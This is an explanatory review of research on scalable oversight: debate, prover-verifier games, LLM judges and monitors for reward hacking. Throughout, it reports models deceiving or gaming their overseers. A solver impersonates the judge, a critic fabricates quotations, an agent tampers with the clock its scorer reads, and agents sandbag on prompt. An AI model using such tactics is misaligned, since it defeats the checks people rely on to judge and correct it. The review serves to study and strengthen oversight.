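*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a small experiment based on the 2023 proposal. It uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and another guesses which words on the table it refers to. There are six good words and four bad ones. The guesser is a fixed program that picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

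The researchers trained Meta's language model Llama 2 to give the clues. The overseers were short programs with deliberate flaws. A lazy overseer ignored two good words, so it sometimes gave too low a score. A negligent overseer ignored two bad words, and a biased one underestimated how similar two bad words were to the clue, so both often gave too high a score. In half the runs, the model also had an adversarial incentive, a reward for making the overseer rate its clue higher than a flawless overseer would.

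| Overseer | True score | Overseer's score | True score, with incentive | Overseer's score, with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Lazy | 3.06 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 1.46 | 3.94 |

With the negligent overseer, the incentive cut the true score by 38% but the overseer's score by only 5%. Ordinary training had already shown that this overseer overrated clues, and adding the incentive showed that it would also approve much worse ones.

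The study tried two ways to help the overseer. In the first, the model named the good words it was aiming at, so the overseer only had to check those, which made laziness harmless. In the second, another model objected by naming a bad word that the guesser would pick too early, which dealt with negligence as well. Neither dealt with bias, because a biased overseer still misjudges the words the models point out. These results follow from how the researchers wrote the programs, so they illustrate how assistance can compensate for a flaw but don't show that it would work with real overseers.

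The experiment also shows that a weak adversary can make an overseer look more robust than it is. When the clue-giver had to name its targets, the incentive lowered the trained model's true score under the negligent overseer from 2.70 to 2.35. The researchers then replaced the model with a program that sampled clues and kept the one with the highest reward. Its true score fell from 2.16 to 1.09. A tester who used only the trained model would have thought the arrangement fairly robust. The program may have done more damage by exploiting noise in the guesser, but that is still a weakness the trained model didn't find.

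One reader of the study pointed out that a model deliberately underperforming would aim for the lowest true score that kept the overseer's score above some acceptable minimum, rather than for a high score. The reader expected such a model to exploit the lazy overseer even when it had to name its targets. A flaw that seems harmless with a model seeking approval might therefore matter with one that is underperforming on purpose.

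### Prover-verifier games

After training an adversary to expose an overseer's weaknesses, the next step is to retrain the overseer on what the adversary found. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set this up as a game between two models. The verifier, a kind of overseer, has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover tries to make it answer "yes" whatever the truth is, so it helps the verifier when the right answer is "yes" and tries to deceive it otherwise. The game is meant to teach the verifier to rely only on the kinds of evidence that the prover can't fake.

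In one task, a verifier had to decide whether a small picture contained a blue plus sign. It could examine only part of the picture, and a prover told it where to look. After the two models were trained together, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it.

In theory, the outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier chooses its strategy first. If the prover chooses first, it does best by sending messages that contain no information, because the verifier could use any pattern in them against it. If the verifier chooses first, a stable outcome requires a rule that no prover can exploit.

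High accuracy during training doesn't prove that the verifier has learned such a rule. It may have learned to recognise an accidental pattern in this particular prover's deceptive messages. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and tested it in two ways. In one, they continued to train the prover against it. In the other, they replaced the prover with a strong optimiser that adjusted each message directly to make it as convincing as possible.

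On the picture task, the verifier trained in the game rejected all false claims from the improved prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. (The paper labels these figures as precision, but they only make sense as the share of false claims rejected.) Both verifiers accepted all the true claims, so they would have scored the same on a test with only honest provers. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their test could have missed false messages too hard for its optimisers to find.

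Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, brought the game to language models at OpenAI. The task was school mathematics with known answers, and the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. One model played two provers, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that did. Each round had two stages:

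1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover, again from its original state, against the new verifier.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. This step count is similar to the time to failure that Ziegler and colleagues measured with people. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three reward rules. When the verifier's initial training had used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, provers trained under two of the three rules still found exploits until the fourth round. With a hundredth as much, no prover found an exploit within 8,000 steps against any verifier after the first.

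Larger verifiers didn't always benefit more from the game. One the same size as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. When the researchers ran the whole game with a reward rule that put correctness ahead of persuasion, the number of steps needed to reach an exploit no longer rose steadily. Anyone who claims that a verifier has become harder to fool therefore needs to specify the kind of adversary.

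The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. Its early wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have only one flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. In a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues consider possibly flawed, people with 45 seconds per solution also found the later ones harder to judge. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check.

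But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the other model. They train a solver only for correctness, then use a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier can check them. In their experiment, also on school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the solver with its translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game 22.3%.

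The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also ran only two rounds and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The change to the sneaky side is more interesting for building test sets. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it can concentrate on making a wrong answer convincing without first solving the problem to find out which answer to avoid. Since the testers also know the correct answer, every wrong solution that convinces the verifier comes with a trusted label.

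### Training against a judge without an answer key

Developers often have no answer key, so they reward a model for answers that a judge accepts as correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how this training affects the judge's errors. The main model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training question from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and then judged them itself without a key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected.

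Zhou compared the final answers with the real answer key, which neither the model nor the judge had access to. The model had to give short answers without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to catch. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers to 1,319 test questions that the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

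A control run supports the explanation that rewarding the judge's approval caused its pass rate to pull away from accuracy. When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the real answer key, using the same data and training method, the gap no longer widened, and accuracy rose by 0.03. Length alone doesn't explain the judge's errors, because the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average after training than before. Those answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

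The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on three quantities. Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. The pass rate is the accepted correct answers plus the accepted wrong ones, or a × t + (1 − a) × f. Subtracting a gives:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The second term can only reduce the gap, and f can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most 1 − a. If a is 0.209, the accuracy before training, the limit is 0.791. The gap after training averaged 0.735, or 93% of the limit. In the run Zhou reports in detail, f was 0.906 and t was 0.965. With accuracy at about 0.20, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72.

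The limit is mostly arithmetic, though Zhou presents it as a prediction that experiments could disprove. No pass rate can exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 minus the current accuracy, however good or bad the judge is. The informative result is how close training came to the limit.

The limit explains why the problem can stay hidden when a model is usually right. With reasoning switched on, accuracy before training was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. But a judge can be poor even when the gap is small. In one of these tests it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

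Judges that the model had never trained against also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The table shows one of Zhou's three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
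| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel accepts an answer only if all three judges do, yet it passed 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than its strictest judge alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have passed 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The table shows the run most favourable to the panel, and the average across all three runs was 65%.

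After training with the panel as the reward, the panel accepted 73% of the wrong answers, up from 41%. The false acceptance rate of Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. This transfer is useful for building test sets, because items from a model trained against one judge can reveal weaknesses in others. It is discouraging for developers who hope to protect themselves by adding more judges of the same kind.

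All of these judges are small by current standards, and they were poor at the task even before training. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both model and judge, the judge's pass rate rose substantially in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. A Llama judge that was strict from the start gave the model less to exploit. Each judge also saw an answer with no opponent arguing against it, so the results don't carry over directly to debate.

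### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judges could have caught most of these errors. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems on its own, but seeing a plausible wrong answer misled it. Telling it to recompute the solution before giving a verdict didn't help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in a test on 128 questions. That rate fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, still with the model's answer in view, and could accept the model's answer only if the two matched.

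This commit-first method should work because a judge that chooses its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The 71.9% false acceptance rate is far higher, so the judge can't have been recomputing independently, regardless of its instructions.

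Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge saw the model's answer only after solving the problem. The judge then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the exploitation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same. In the repeat with Gemma, the judge that solved problems first also had reasoning switched on and a budget of 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement there may have come from the extra reasoning.

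The method's benefit depends on how accurate the judge's own answers are, as Zhou's programming experiment shows. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge selected the one it rated best, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. Having the judge write its own program first reduced the gap between pass rate and accuracy from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

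Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, showed in September that the same problem can affect a much stronger judge. The experiment used repeated selection without training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 12 batches of eight programs, and the two best from each batch served as the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests available to the search, and half from Claude Opus 4.8 acting as judge. A separate set of hidden tests determined whether each program was correct.

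One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs failed the hidden tests but got at least 0.8 from the judge. These programs typically also merged intervals that didn't touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The judge described what the faulty line did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no failing program scored 0.8 or higher in either run.

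On a second task, reading durations written as text, the same change increased the number of wrong programs with high scores from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own solution accepted badly written durations that it should have rejected, and it passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the search learned to reproduce this mistake, and the programs ended up with exactly the same pass rate as the judge's solution while their scores averaged 0.99. In the other run, the programs eventually did better than the judge.

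The study is small, and two of its four tasks were too easy to show any effect. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, so has an interest in finding fault with them. Two of the hidden tests checked for something the task descriptions hadn't asked for, but removing them changed none of the counts. Gozel also examined the default settings of eight popular evaluation packages. Of the 24 settings where the method could apply, none made the judge answer first, and nine used the weaker instruction to reason with the answer already in view.

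Gozel recommends asking a judge to solve a few of the tasks and checking its solutions before relying on this method. The check cost pennies. Surprisingly, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus 4.8 solved it in one of three. Neither solved the duration task. When Haiku served as an ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A model that is stronger in general may therefore be a worse judge of a particular task.

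The check also gives some reason to think the perfect result on intervals was partly luck. The judge commits to one solution before scoring begins, so if Opus gets the task right only a third of the time, the chance of a correct solution in both runs was about 1 in 9. Three attempts are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

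## Debates in which one side defends a false answer

In a debate, two models or two people argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. When one side defends a wrong answer, its opponent tries to point out the fault, which a judge reading that answer alone would have to find without help. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do, hoping that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The judge can usually question the adviser but hears from no opponent.

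Most of these experiments were designed to test whether debate helps the judge. The transcripts can also be reused as test items for other judges. The experimenters know the right answer and assign a debater to defend a false one, so each transcript has a trusted label.

### One question argued two ways

Suppose a ferry did not sail from 5 to 20 March because the harbour authority had closed the channel for dredging. The debaters are asked why the ferry stopped, and one side defends the false answer that its engine had broken down. Both sides can search the ferry company's whole log. The judge sees only what they write, but software checks that their quotations are genuine.

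The debater defending the false answer quotes an entry from 3 March, in which an engineer finds a cracked cylinder and takes the ferry out of service. The honest debater replies with an entry from 4 March, in which the engineer fits a new cylinder, and with the notice closing the channel. The first debater then argues that the repair was temporary, and the judge has to decide.

In a consultancy on the same false answer, the judge reads the 3 March entry and must think to ask whether anyone fixed the engine. The adviser can reply with another genuine quotation about how serious the crack was. A judge in a debate would be in much the same position if the honest debater overlooked the 4 March entry.

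Judge accuracy is the share of sessions in which the judge picks the right answer. The false side's win rate is how often the judge accepts the false answer when someone defends it. In a debate someone always does, so this rate is 100% minus the accuracy. In consultancy the adviser normally defends the right answer half the time, so the two measures need not add up to 100%. If a judge believes 90 of 100 honest advisers and 50 of 100 dishonest ones, its accuracy is 70%, but the false side's win rate is 50%.

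Testers can also count how often the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge reports at least 95% confidence in 80 of 200 debates, and 8 of those 80 verdicts are wrong. A developer who rechecks only the verdicts below 95% confidence would then accept wrong answers in 10% of the debates they don't recheck.

### Stories the judge cannot read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues held 413 debates and consultancies on hard questions about science fiction stories. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debating team. As in the ferry example, the experts could read the story and quote short passages, while the human judge saw only the arguments and quotations.

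When people played the experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who defended a false answer won 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the false side in debates. Judges were still overconfident in debates, where 12% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence were wrong.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 played the experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did. It was also less persuasive when defending false answers in consultancy. Judges from the same small group accepted those answers 13% of the time from GPT-4 and 40% of the time from people.

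In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question but made the AI experts more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Without any arguments, people answered 60% of the questions correctly and AI judges 48%.

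| Study | Experts | Judges | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 | AI | 76% | 54% |

In consultancy, choosing the most persuasive argument helped false answers more than true ones, so judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. In debate, it helped the honest side more, and accuracy rose. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use debate for supervision, but a tester looking for hard cases would do better to strengthen only the false side.

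Human judges in these debates were fairly good at knowing when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. This means human judges were wrong with at least 75% confidence in about 4% of all debates. The AI judges were overconfident, giving some verdicts with more than 98% confidence even though swapping the order of the two answers reversed them.

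All these results depend on quotations that the judge can trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, the judge's accuracy fell because the debater defending the false answer could lie about the story more easily.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

When the story is hidden from the judge, the honest debater has an advantage because one well-chosen quotation can settle the question. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

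Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout, but debate compared much less favorably with having the judge answer alone. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, reading a debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, made no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters, less accurate. Neither choosing the best of four arguments nor adding rounds made much difference to accuracy.

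Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the adviser choose its own answer. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time, and judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

Results with newer models are also mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic with no assigned side agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

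For the three pairs that benefited, the critic cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points without much changing how often the judge rejected correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than merely summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, a judge that didn't benefit, the judge had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of consultancies but in only 16% to 31% of debates.

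The critic's opening message accounted for nearly all the benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the openings gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. The explanation is still tentative because it is based on only five pairs of models, and the gain for one pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt.

### What people gain from a debate

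In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments and more than 75,000 AI judgments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote debates on unfamiliar technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy defended a true statement and another a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

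In the main experiment with people, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), which matches 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's low starting point probably explains part of the contrast. If reading a debate had only made people guess again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. A final score of 57.6% from 92 people is also within sampling error of chance. The experiment is good evidence that people changed their minds in the right direction, but much weaker evidence that they became reliable judges.

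In one version of the experiment, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). After debate, both AI judges were still far more accurate than the human judges. The contrast in the paper's title refers to how much judges improve rather than how accurate they are.

Carro and colleagues also combined several judges. A weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy. When copies of the same AI model deliberated, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. It is therefore doubtful that adding more copies of one judge protects against a persuasive false argument.

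People can respond to how a debater argues as well as to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and 68 debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote the true side's arguments in some debates and the false side's in others, making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or exploiting first impressions.

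On average, the changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). That is half the effect of switching the rhetoric from one side to the other, which changed a suspect's chance of being chosen by about 17 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone.

These debates were partly mined, because Liu and colleagues screened them with six AI judges and kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away. Unfiltered debates might sway people less. All 68 debates also came from just four stories. Still, the result suggests that a search against AI judges can produce arguments that sway people too.

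### Why a weak liar makes a judge look safe

When a judge does well on false arguments, it can be difficult to tell whether the judge is hard to fool or the arguments are poor. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with a form of consultancy in which the adviser always lies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and instructions to defend wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the verifier, could question it for up to 12 rounds and was not told about the instructions.

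The verifier accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.307), so the extra instruction may not have made Sonnet any better at defending wrong answers.

When the same two models discussed the same questions without any instruction to deceive, Sonnet's first answer was wrong on 47 questions, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers unchanged, or 15%. This is higher than the rate at which Haiku accepted the false answers Sonnet gave when instructed to deceive. But the sample is small (95% interval 7% to 28%), and questions that Sonnet gets wrong are probably harder for Haiku too. On a much harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers, or 32%.

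The low acceptance rates also had a price. Without the deceptive instructions, Haiku accepted only 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers unchanged.

Sincere mistakes might be more convincing partly because models argue more persuasively for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) asked four models for their positions on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's position stayed the same after rewording. In debates on these questions, the models won more often when defending their own positions. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own position as better. None of the questions had a correct answer, so the study separates the effect of conviction from that of truth, but it can't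 show how conviction affects a judge's error rate.

Debaters can also be reluctant to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues noticed that theirs often conceded, and reduced this by changing the prompts and using the most plausible wrong answer to each question. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues suspected that honesty training had hampered their dishonest debaters, and suggested repeating the work with models that had not received it. A judge that performs well against a model trained to be honest may do much worse against one without that training.

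Human debaters are more willing to lie, but they may not find the best lies. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have missed winning strategies for the false side or given up on them too soon. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal this, because the reader would have to invent the missing strategy and then guess whether the judge would have fallen for it. The good result therefore covers only the kinds of lie that the debaters tried.

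The honest debater's skill also affects the score. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. A better honest debater would have prevented some of those errors, so they reflect the debater's weakness more than the judge's. A useful report on a debate test would therefore give the strength of both sides. One simple way to check the dishonest debater's strength is to use the same model as a consultant and measure how often judges accept its false answers when nobody contradicts them.

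### Arguments too long to refute

Even an expert opponent may be unable to expose a false argument, a difficulty researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the debater defending the false answer offers a proof with 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. It can only pick a step at random for the judge to check, and 199 times in 200 that step will be sound. A valid proof of the same length would pass the same check, so the judge usually can't tell the two apart.

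Most debate experiments leave almost no room for long arguments whose errors are hard to find. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words a turn, and the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues limited them to 100. Questions about short stories also rarely depend on a long chain of reasoning. Good results in these settings are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would review a long proof or a large computer program. Elasky and colleagues mention a theoretical format, prover-estimator debate, that is meant to reduce the risk from such arguments, but their own experiments used a different format.

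Michael and colleagues hope that a judge who can't follow such an argument will at least report being unsure. A developer could then send the case to someone else instead of accepting a confident error. This would work only if high confidence meant high accuracy, but their own judges were overconfident when they reported the highest confidence.

### How results change with the gap in strength

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how overseers and their opponents improve as models become more capable. They used four games, including debate and a game in which one model hides a malicious change in a program and another looks for it. Each model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. In the Elo system, which is used in chess, a player rated 400 points below another has about a 9% chance of winning.

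In debates on questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues call the debaters' lack of improvement an expected consequence of the adversarial format. An opponent's replies probably cancel much of what a stronger debater gains. In the programming game, overseers hardly improved with general ability, while attackers improved quickly, mostly because more of their malicious changes worked, not because they hid them better.

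The researchers then used these trends to estimate how well a chain of overseers might work, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 73% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The chances were lower for models that were stronger than that.

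Debate does best, but it still fails almost half the time, which is far too often for an overseer that has to stop serious harm. The favourable trend may not hold generally either, since on one of the other three question sets, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. The calculation also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. If two capable models cooperated to deceive the judge, the judge would lose the main protection that debate offers.

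A judge's test-set score against today's debaters can't simply be assumed to hold against stronger ones. Testers can measure how the score changes by running the same judge against debaters of several strengths. They should also vary the strength of the honest and dishonest debaters separately, since a stronger honest debater can hide the effect of a stronger dishonest one.

### Debaters trained against the judge

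Training can produce persuasive tactics that a model wouldn't use when simply told to argue. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the hidden-story questions. Training it to win debates raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points when two copies of it debated each other. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. Showing the judge arguments for both answers, without any rebuttal, closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge seeing both sides rather than from rebuttal.

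Before training began, Arnesen and colleagues retrained the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts to make it less agreeable and better calibrated. It had initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though half of them were defending a false answer. Even if it believed every honest consultant, it must have believed at least 44% of the dishonest ones. The main results therefore describe a more skeptical judge than the unmodified model available to developers.

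In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) put a judge under much heavier pressure. They trained one model to play both a solver that answers competition mathematics problems and a critic that argues against the answer. A weaker judge, which they never retrained, decided whether each answer was correct. They used the answer key only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained a solver without a critic.

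Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments written as if by the judge, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of the solver's answers contained comments impersonating another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

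With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the answer key. The gain in peak accuracy is small. More importantly, accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, which matters when developers have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

This depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The critic's reward was highest when the judge rejected an answer, whether or not the answer was right. Once the solver was right three quarters of the time, the critic usually earned its reward by attacking correct answers. Telling it to confirm correct answers made no difference by the end of training.

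When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed it. Giving the solver a chance to reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

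The word limit keeps the critic from winning through length alone, but it also gives an honest critic little room to explain a subtle error. The solver's solution has no such limit, so a long wrong proof may have an advantage over a short objection. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and consider finding less restrictive ways to balance the debate an important problem for future work.

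Testers could use both trained models to build a test set. The solver trained without a critic produces wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the critic produces false objections that lead the judge to reject correct answers. The answer key provides labels for both, so the test set could measure both false acceptances and false alarms.

Prompting alone would be a poor way to keep a model lying through this kind of training. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but during training the solvers stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly. The researchers think this happened because being right was an easier way to win than lying. To keep an adversary dishonest, testers have to assign it the false answer throughout or, as with sneaky provers, reward it only for wrong answers that succeed.

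## Mined failures compared with failures that arise unprompted

Researchers deliberately produced most of the failures described so far by telling a model to lie, rewarding it for fooling a judge or planting an error. Models also misbehave without being asked to, often because a shortcut earns the same credit as doing the work. A developer who tests a monitor on deliberate misbehaviour needs to know whether the result also holds for unprompted misbehaviour.

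### Scoring a monitor on reward hacking

Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing what its designers intended. One example comes from the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. An agent had to speed up a program, but it altered the clock that the scoring script read, so the program seemed to take a thousandth of its real time. The monitor in this case, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

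Testers often summarise such suspicion scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a monitor that ranks every bad run above every good one gets 1.

AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so testers also fix the false alarm rate and count how many bad runs the monitor catches. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), for example, sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs.

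Two monitors can both have an AUROC of 0.95 but catch very different shares of bad runs at a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose one monitor ranks 90% of the bad runs as more suspicious than every good run and scatters the rest at random among the good runs. It catches about 90% of the bad runs. A second monitor that mixes all the bad runs evenly with the most suspicious tenth of the good runs catches only 50%.

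### Spontaneous and prompted runs in MALT

MALT contains 103 runs in which an agent hacked its reward unprompted. It also has 1,505 runs in which METR prompted agents to sandbag (deliberately underperform) or behave in related ways. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

The spontaneous failures look easier to catch, but the two groups also contain different behaviours. METR found no severe sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that arose unprompted, and its attempts to prompt reward hacking mostly failed. A hack usually leaves traces in the code, whereas sandbagging can look like an honest failure. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging but hardly worse at detecting reward hacking, although few of the hacking runs had any visible reasoning to hide.

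Agents in the prompted runs also often mentioned their instructions to sabotage the task, so METR had another model rewrite these remarks to present sabotage as the agent's own wish. An agent that states this wish is still easier to catch than one that doesn't, and METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious.

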